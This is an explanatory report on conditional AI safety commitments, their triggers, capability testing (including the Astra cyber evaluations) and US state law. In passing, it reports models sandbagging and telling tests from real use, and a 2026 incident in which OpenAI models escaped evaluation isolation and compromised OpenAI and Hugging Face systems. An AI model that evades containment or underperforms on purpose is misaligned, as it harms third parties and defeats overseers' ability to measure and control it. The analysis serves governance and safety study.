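# Conditional AI safety commitments and sector regulation: triggers, verification and enforcement

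## What a conditional safety commitment is

A conditional AI safety commitment, also called an "if-then commitment", is a promise or legal duty of the form "if X is found, then Y must be done". X is a finding about an AI model, most often that it has gained a dangerous ability. Y is a set of protections, and if they are not ready in time, the developer (the company that trains the model) must hold back the model's release or stop developing it. These commitments cover general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote the first commitments as company policy from 2023 onwards, and lawmakers have since begun to draw on them.

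AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". A conditional commitment addresses it by specifying in advance what will be done and what evidence will trigger it.

### The five parts

A conditional safety commitment has a trigger (the finding or event that activates it), a test that shows whether the model has met the trigger, a decision-maker who judges the result, a required response, and usually some exceptions. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, states the trigger and response unusually plainly in its safety framework, the document in which a developer publishes such commitments. As quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), G42 ties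 each capability threshold to one level of protection for deployment and another for security, and must reach both before a model reaches the threshold. If it cannot reach the deployment level, it must restrict deployment. If it cannot reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. The harsher response to weak security makes sense because keeping an unsafe model away from customers does not stop a thief from taking it from a badly guarded server.

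Who makes the decision matters as much as the wording. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment follows. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the Trust must approve the assessment only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. The chief executive therefore judges the risk while also running the business that would bear the cost of a response.

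### Karnofsky's example: the novice and the weapon

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, gives the fullest worked example. Karnofsky had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. In his example, a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to produce such weapons, and very few of those would want to, but anyone with access to the model could get that knowledge.

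Karnofsky calls his trigger a "tripwire". It is reached when a model can interactively advise a malicious actor to the point where that actor would have a "substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In a footnote, he gives greater than 10 percent as an example of "substantial". He imagines an actor who probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. He leaves "catastrophically damaging" open, but offers Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point.

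The 10 percent is the chance of success for one person of this description who has already decided to try and has the model's help. The extra danger also depends on how many such people try and how often they would succeed without the model. If N people try in a year, and the model raises each one's chance from p₀ to p₁, the expected number of additional successes is N × (p₁ − p₀). The cut-off fixes only p₁. If p₀ is close to zero and ten people try each year, a model exactly at the cut-off would add about one catastrophe a year, and 10 percent looks recklessly lenient. If one person tries every twenty years, the same model would add about one every two centuries. Karnofsky gives the 10 percent figure as an illustration and does not derive it.

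The commitment then requires the developer to deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined actor from getting such advice out of it, and to store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the trained numbers that make the model work. Both protections are needed because users have found patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, that get round a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can undo that training altogether. A developer that cannot provide both protections should not deploy or even store the model. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

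The ideal test would give non-experts the model and basic equipment, ask them to produce and release a real weapon, and compare them with a control group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A poor score on easy questions is decent evidence that the model is far from the trigger, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by committing to respond once tests suggest the model is near the trigger.

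In 2024, Karnofsky wrote that even the best models were not close to his tripwire. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, so it switched on its stricter "ASL-3" protections, as Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) explains. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The table compares his example with the Anthropic policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, and that Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. The policy's trigger has the same form as his but no numerical threshold, and its response is considerably looser.

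| Part | Karnofsky, 2024 example | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model gives a malicious non-expert a substantial chance (say, over 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
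| Test | Trials with human participants, or cheaper approximations of them | No fixed test; the company weighs evaluations and other evidence in Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Decision-maker | Left to the company or regulator that adopts the commitment | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Required response | Reliable protection against misuse and theft, or no deployment and no storage | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections; the company expects to meet its stricter industry-wide standard but does not guarantee it |
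| Exceptions | An optional escape clause if a rival outside the commitment is close to building more capable models | A firm promise to delay development applies only in stated competitive situations, such as a clear lead over every rival |

### From three companies to a common practice

Anthropic announced its first policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a "beta" Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. Karnofsky compared the early versions and found that they shared the same idea but differed in strength. OpenAI graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. It could deploy only models whose risk was medium or below after safeguards were applied, and could continue developing only those at high or below. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on US laboratory biosafety standards, and promised to pause whenever its models became too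 capable for its safeguards. Google DeepMind named its triggers but had not yet decided which protections each would require.

Governments took up the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain how it would stay below them. The companies also committed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. They set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

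By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had counted 12 companies that had published or updated a safety framework during the previous year. Most of the frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI systems, but they differ in what each risk rating requires. Meta's framework rules out releasing a model rated "high" and requires development to stop if the rating is "critical". NVIDIA's top rating requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, which can be the company's own AI ethics committee. The frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, so even a rough figure like Karnofsky's 10 percent is unusual. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that where outsiders cannot compare or audit thresholds, a company can justify its own speed of release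 and still claim to meet commitments much like its competitors'.

### Reasons for the form, and its limits

Karnofsky's main argument for conditions is political. People who expect the dangerous capability soon can support the commitment because it would bring in protections soon. People who think the capability is decades away, or will never come, can support it too, because they would expect it to require little beyond running some tests. A written trigger also helps in practice, because it gives test designers something definite to test for and lets a developer that expects to reach it in a few years hire and budget accordingly. Companies can also try several ways of applying a rule before any legislature fixes one.

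There is some evidence for the planning benefit. Karnofsky believes the policy led Anthropic to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks, for a narrow set of dangerous uses, than it otherwise would have, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. Anthropic (2026) makes a similar claim in its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy. Neither source is independent, since Anthropic is describing its own conduct and Karnofsky led the work on that version. But Karnofsky is frank about the failures. He saw no plausible way to reach the security required at the policy's higher levels within about two years without a pause or something close to it, and version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

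The change set off an argument about what the word "commitment" means. In the replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, critics said that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the promise whenever it likes, and one wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky answered that he had always written with regulation in mind and had generally discussed escape clauses. The 2024 paper supports his account. In it, he says that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run, and that regulators should be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. But the paper's opening definition includes the words "we will delay AI deployment and/or development", which a reader could reasonably take literally.

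Conditional commitments would have other limits even if a law backed them. They suit discrete catastrophes that someone can identify beforehand and prevent. Harms that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and Karnofsky thinks it may be better to notice and react to those as they occur. Nobody can set a trigger for a risk they haven't thought of. Open models, whose weights the developer makes public, pose a different problem because anyone can remove their safeguards. Karnofsky sees a case for banning the open release of models past the tripwire, but he weighs it against the large benefits of open models and doesn't settle the question.

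### From promises to audits to regulation

Karnofsky expected conditional commitments to develop in stages. For a year or two, more institutions would publish voluntary commitments, and government AI safety institutes would advise on where to set the triggers. Industry standards and outside audits would come next. Legislators would then base regulations on the commitments that had proved practical, "imaginably as soon as two or so years" after the paper.

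The promises came as he expected, but laws then arrived before standardised audits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the EU, California and New York have adopted binding rules that draw on company frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there were still no standardised external audits of whether developers follow those frameworks. Karnofsky wrote that month that the promising laws largely ask a developer to have such a policy, and that none had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause. The US federal government still relies on promises. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December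 by Microsoft, a Seoul signatory, calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

### One model, many regulators

Most existing regulation governs activities, and little of it concerns AI models as such. A sector regulator is a public body that supervises one industry or activity, such as banking, medicines or energy. It typically licenses firms or products, sets rules, carries out inspections, and can fine a firm or withdraw its permission to operate. Its powers cover the firms in its sector. In relation to AI, these firms are mostly deployers, meaning organisations that use a developer's model in their own work. The developer may hold no licence from any sector regulator.

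The same general-purpose model can help a bank review loan applications, summarise a patient's record, write code for a grid operator and answer a virologist's question. Banking, health, energy and biosecurity authorities each have an interest in part of what it does, and export controls may apply if its weights cross a border. But the developer's decision about a trigger applies to the whole model, so it affects every deployer at once. If the developer restricted the model because of what it could teach a would-be terrorist, a hospital using it for discharge letters might lose it the same day.

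Sector regulation can in turn affect whether a commitment is triggered. Karnofsky points out that sufficient restrictions on precursor materials or DNA synthesis could make a weapon infeasible to produce even with expert advice. His trigger depends on the novice's chance of success, which depends partly on rules that do not mention AI. A biosecurity regulator could in principle bring a model back below the threshold without anyone changing it.

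Whether commitments of this kind can work across sectors depends on how they fit with existing rules, who other than the decision-maker verifies whether a model has met a trigger, and what enforces the response. The commitments can conflict with existing rules, for instance when a developer's duty to withdraw a model collides with a bank's duty to keep its services running. On verification, Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its systems lacked the relevant capabilities, because under the old policy the opposite finding would have required a pause or slowdown. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but outsiders have little means of checking. If a model meets a trigger and its developer carries on anyway, the main sanction under a voluntary framework is embarrassment. Karnofsky regards that as a strong incentive, though Anthropic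 withdrew its promise to pause before it ever had to act on it.

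## How triggers are written and measured

Most triggers in developers' safety frameworks describe a capability, meaning something a model could do or help a person do. To apply a trigger, a developer must also choose a test and a score that counts as meeting the trigger. Companies are more open about the wording of triggers than about the scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that OpenAI's framework has almost nothing on the tests, which appear in the system cards the company publishes with its models.

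### Capability triggers

Developers word their triggers for chemical and biological weapons in much the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices trying to create known threats. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) quotes Google DeepMind's 2024 wording, "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". None of the three quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful", so two careful testers could disagree about whether the same model qualifies.

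The baselines differ more. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compared it with "other means" and gave no date. For its harder trigger, on novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is useful because models improve in small steps. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, its models could go from harmless to dangerous without any single step looking significant.

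OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still applied it in September 2026, although *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming.

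The triggers for AI that speeds up AI research include numbers. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The doubling is measured against progress without significant help from AI, and that baseline will get harder to estimate as AI does more of the work. One of OpenAI's Critical signs is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the acceleration would be months old before anyone could confirm it.

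A developer can miss a capability by testing with too few attempts or poor tools. It can also choose which capabilities to list. OpenAI tracks only those that meet five criteria, including that they be measurable. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to its other policies. Months earlier, Karnofsky had listed a dramatic gain in the cost-effectiveness of persuasion as one of six candidate triggers.

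### Risk, size, incidents and sector conditions

Some triggers depend on an estimate of overall risk, which combines what a model can do with who might misuse it and how well the safeguards work. Anthropic has moved toward this approach, conceding that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. A risk estimate can account for a new jailbreak or a new kind of attacker, which a capability score would not reflect. But outsiders then have no score to check, and Anthropic admits that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. A company in a hurry can lower its estimate by assuming that few people will attack or that its safeguards will hold. The estimate also no longer holds once either assumption stops being true.

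OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. The trigger is the training run itself, so the developer would have to provide the documentation whatever the capability tests have found.

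Computing power and revenue are much easier to check, because they appear in training records and company accounts and nobody has to run a dangerous experiment. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. But neither number measures danger. A developer can end a run just under the limit, and a small company with a dangerous model may fall below the revenue threshold. Training totals are also becoming less informative, because Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from letting it use more computing power when it answers. These thresholds are better suited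 to deciding which developers must run the other tests.

OpenAI has suggested a different general metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company would use perplexity with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold shared by all developers, but has not said where that threshold should be.

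An incident can also be a trigger. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a 2026 case in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations run with reduced safeguards. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks. With an incident trigger, the company has to detect an event and judge how serious it was, usually from logs and an investigation. It will have fewer incidents to act on if it monitors poorly or defines "incident" narrowly.

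Incident triggers also take effect too late to protect the first victim, so they suit harms that society can absorb once and then guard against. Karnofsky gives the example that if criminals used AI for fraud on a large scale, the early cases would probably lead banks to spend more on detection before the damage became overwhelming. He therefore leaves fraud off his list of capabilities that need a commitment in advance.

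A trigger could also be a condition in one sector. For example, a hypothetical health regulator might require extra checks once a hospital lets a model change prescriptions without a clinician's approval, and a hypothetical banking regulator might act when AI-assisted fraud passes a set share of payments. The health regulator would check the hospital's record of what the model can access, and the banking regulator would check the bank's loss data. A hospital could avoid the extra checks by having a clinician approve every change without reading it, and a review would go out of date as soon as staff gave the model wider access.

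### Why danger is easier to show than safety

A model that breaks into a well-defended test network has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have refused the task or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

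A model can also fail every attempt by chance. One with a true success rate of 22 percent would fail twelve independent attempts in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). Twelve straight failures therefore cannot rule out a model that succeeds one time in five, a rate high enough to be useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

Easy tests avoided this problem only while models still failed them. Karnofsky proposed preparing "limit evals" for when models pass the easy tests. These would be the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run and use for decisions. In one, the model would walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test would remain to show that it lacked it. Karnofsky argues that a developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on that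 assumption.

Developers can correct for some of these problems when they score the tests. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This can make a real difference, since GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave only a limited answer 30 percent of the time on one biology test. If sandbagging is a concern and testers cannot overcome it, OpenAI's framework calls for a conservative upper bound on what the model might have scored. The number of attempts also affects the score. On its hacking puzzles, OpenAI records whether a model succeeds at least once in twelve tries. A model with a 10 percent chance on each independent try would succeed at least once 72 percent of the time.

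### GPT-5.3-Codex and the buffer

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had launched with that rating. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company says that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. (The release later led to a legal dispute over whether OpenAI had kept to its framework.)

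OpenAI found that past cyberattacks that caused severe harm had each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It used one benchmark for each skill. Professional "capture the flag" puzzles tested whether the model could find and exploit flaws, CVE-Bench tested whether it could do so consistently against real web applications, and an internal "Cyber Range" tested multi-step attacks on an emulated network. OpenAI set a warning level, called a "canary threshold", for each benchmark. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

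OpenAI describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, because the puzzles follow scripted attack paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the Cyber Range had no defenders to notice and interrupt the attack. Models with different ratings could also have similar scores. GPT-5.2-Codex missed High because it was not consistent enough, yet it scored 87 percent on CVE-Bench, compared with 90 percent for its successor. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The CVE-Bench result alone would be a weak reason to put the two models in different categories, though OpenAI also weighed the other tests.

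With a canary threshold, the developer responds to a warning score set somewhat below the level it fears, which leaves a buffer. The buffer has to cover test error and any progress the model makes before protections are ready. If scores rise by g points a month, the developer tests every T months, new safeguards take S months to build, and the test can be wrong by e points, the buffer should be at least g × (T + S) + e. If scores rise faster, the developer needs a wider buffer or more frequent tests.

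Companies that say they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability do not always settle the question soon afterward. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. By contrast, the uncertainty behind Anthropic's 2025 precaution on biological weapons was still unresolved months later.

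The Astra tests also show how quickly a benchmark can lose its value. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did far better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) during the test. In separate tests led by experts, it turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that took control of the host computer.

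### A worked example of test error

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10 percent of new models have a dangerous capability, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and clears 90 percent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The test catches 80 of them and misses 20. Of the 900 safe models, it clears 810 and wrongly flags 90.

Of the 170 models that test positive, 80 are dangerous, or about 47 percent. Of the 830 that test negative, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.4 percent. Even with a fairly good test, a model that tests positive is about as likely to be safe as dangerous, because safe models are so much more common. A negative result cuts the probability of danger to about a quarter of what it was.

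If the developer raises the cut-off score for a positive result, it will get fewer false alarms but miss more dangerous models. Lowering the cut-off has the opposite effect. The second and third rows of the table also use invented figures.

| Score needed for a positive | Dangerous models caught, of 100 | Safe models flagged, of 900 | Chance of danger after a positive | Chance of danger after a negative |
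|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 90 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Higher | 60 | 18 | 77% | 4.3% |
| Lower | 95 | 270 | 26% | 0.8% |

The higher cut-off prevents false alarms for 72 safe models but lets through 20 additional dangerous ones. A false alarm causes delay and lost sales for the developer, and customers have to wait for the model or get a restricted version. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its extra checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. The harm from a missed danger falls mainly on members of the public, who had no part in choosing the cut-off. A developer that sets its own cut-off therefore has a commercial reason to set it high.

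The example also helps explain why a developer might add protections without proof that a model is dangerous. Suppose the protections cost C and would prevent an expected harm of H if the model were dangerous. They are worth having whenever the probability of danger exceeds C/H. If H is 50 times C, the threshold is 2 percent, so even a model that passed the original test should have them, because its probability of danger is still 2.4 percent. If H is only 10 times C, the threshold is 10 percent, and a model that passed can go without them.

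Combining tests also changes the error rates. If a developer ran three independent tests, each as accurate as the original, and raised the alarm only when a model tested positive on all three, it would catch just 51 percent of dangerous models (0.8³) and flag almost no safe ones. If one positive were enough, it would catch 99 percent of dangerous models and flag 27 percent of safe ones. OpenAI's rule for GPT-5.3-Codex required a positive result on every test. Such a rule can still be cautious if the threshold for each test is low. Real tests also overlap, so the figures for independent tests overstate the effect of combining them. But when a developer reports that a model "did not meet all the thresholds", readers also need to know how many it did meet.

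A negative result also becomes less reliable as the dangerous capability becomes more common, even if the test does not change. If half of all new models had the capability, a model that tested negative on the original test would have an 18 percent chance of having it, up from 2.4 percent. A developer that kept treating a negative result as sufficient evidence of safety would be taking a much larger risk than when it adopted the rule.

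### The UK's hardest cyber range

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an outside test that bears directly on OpenAI's Critical rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls. AISI's earlier test networks had a weak path for the model to find, but the builders of Zero Energy planted none. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that they spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity authority, reviewed the design.

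| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

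AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results fit the part of the definition about attacking hardened targets with only a broad goal. The test had limits, though. AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The error weakens the claim that the models could break into a similar company from outside. It affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol less, provided that Sol started with the same access.

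Another outside tester, the security company Irregular, found less capability. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". The model scored 52 percent at evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Evasion is the skill least tested by a network without active defenders, so the two sets of results are compatible. They also expose a gap in OpenAI's trigger. Its definition relies on the word "hardened", so whether a model is Critical could depend on whether a hardened target must include people watching for intruders.

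OpenAI had already rated both models Critical when AISI published, so the test only confirmed that decision. It still matters that an outside body obtained supporting evidence on a network it had built itself. But AISI will need a harder test soon. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". A model first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

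A trigger tied to one company's model also becomes less effective as other companies catch up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the leading closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months, down from six to ten. AISI cautions that this finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability. If they do, restrictions on the first model to reach a trigger will give defenders some months to prepare.

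### What a bank or health regulator can learn from a trigger

A sector regulator can learn little from a capability trigger about the everyday risks of using a model. OpenAI designed its thresholds around "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that caused a bank to lose $20 billion, or contributed to 200 deaths in hospitals, would fall well short of that. OpenAI also tracks only harms that existing tools could not cause in the same way and that are either immediate or impossible to remedy. Unfair loan decisions and missed diagnoses long predate AI, and a regulator can often order a remedy for them. OpenAI says its other safety measures address lesser harms, but the High and Critical ratings do not cover those harms.

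The ratings also measure the wrong quality for a hospital regulator, who needs to know how often a model gets a dose wrong in a discharge letter. Bengio and colleagues describe capabilities as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some hard tasks and failing at simpler ones. A model far below every trigger could therefore be unsafe for discharge letters, and one rated Critical might write them very well.

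Cybersecurity is the main exception. A cyber rating describes what attackers may soon be able to do, and they target banks and hospitals, so the rating matters even to a hospital that uses no AI. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A banking regulator could reasonably ask its firms whether their defences assume that a skilled, sustained attack costs far more than $168.

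One threshold in Anthropic's policy comes closer to a sector regulator's concerns. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies and perhaps later in government and other high-stakes settings. The catastrophic outcome is still far beyond an ordinary bank failure, but a bank regulator can already inspect reliance and access. The developer knows more about the model's capacity for sabotage, but the bank knows which of its systems the model can change, so a trigger for this risk in banking would need evidence from both.

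## How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own trigger did not break any American law written for AI. In California it now risks a civil penalty, even though the developer still writes the trigger. A promise becomes a legal duty in steps. A company first publishes a safety framework voluntarily. A legislature can then require publication, require the company to follow its framework, and forbid misleading statements about its compliance. Finally, the state can set the standard itself. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws without taking that last step, and the European Union has partly taken it.

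### From publication to a standard set by the state

A voluntary promise carries some legal risk because general consumer law can apply to false claims about a product. But the company decides whether to publish the promise, how much to include in it and when to take it down.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence belongs at this first step. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.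 The Accord creates no regulatory requirements, though it leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". None of the four layers specifies a finding that would oblige a company to stop, so the Accord is not itself a conditional commitment.

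California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires each of the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework on ten topics. These include how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies protections after an assessment, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of its own internal use of its models. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

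A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings concern far larger disasters, so a company that tested only for those would have no threshold for many of the harms the statute covers.

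The words "comply with" turn the promise into a duty. A large developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation, and the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. An exemption for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances applies only to the ban on misleading statements. On the face of the text, a company that honestly misreads its own framework therefore has a defence to the charge of misleading the public but not to the charge of breaking the framework.

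In June 2025, New York's lawmakers passed a bill that would have barred a developer from deploying a model if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December but negotiated an amendment, which she signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. As amended, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no such bar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's $500 million revenue threshold.

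New York's RAISE Act copies California's duty to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, but where California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" its thresholds, New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company could describe an approach to thresholds without stating one, but that description would be harder to defend in New York as a detailed account. The New York duty has not yet taken effect, so no court has tested the difference.

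New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts, so filing it is more like registering a business than obtaining a licence. The office that receives it is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so one department will oversee both New York's banks and the developers whose models they use. The Act also grants rulemaking authority, which could eventually move New York closer to a state standard.

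Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the law as modelled substantially on those of the other two states, with published frameworks, transparency reports and disclosure statements. Illinois adds an annual outside audit, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audit tests companies against their own standards. The law firm Akerman loosely compares SB 315 to federal securities law, because the state requires disclosure and leaves others to judge what a company discloses. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and finds the same core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

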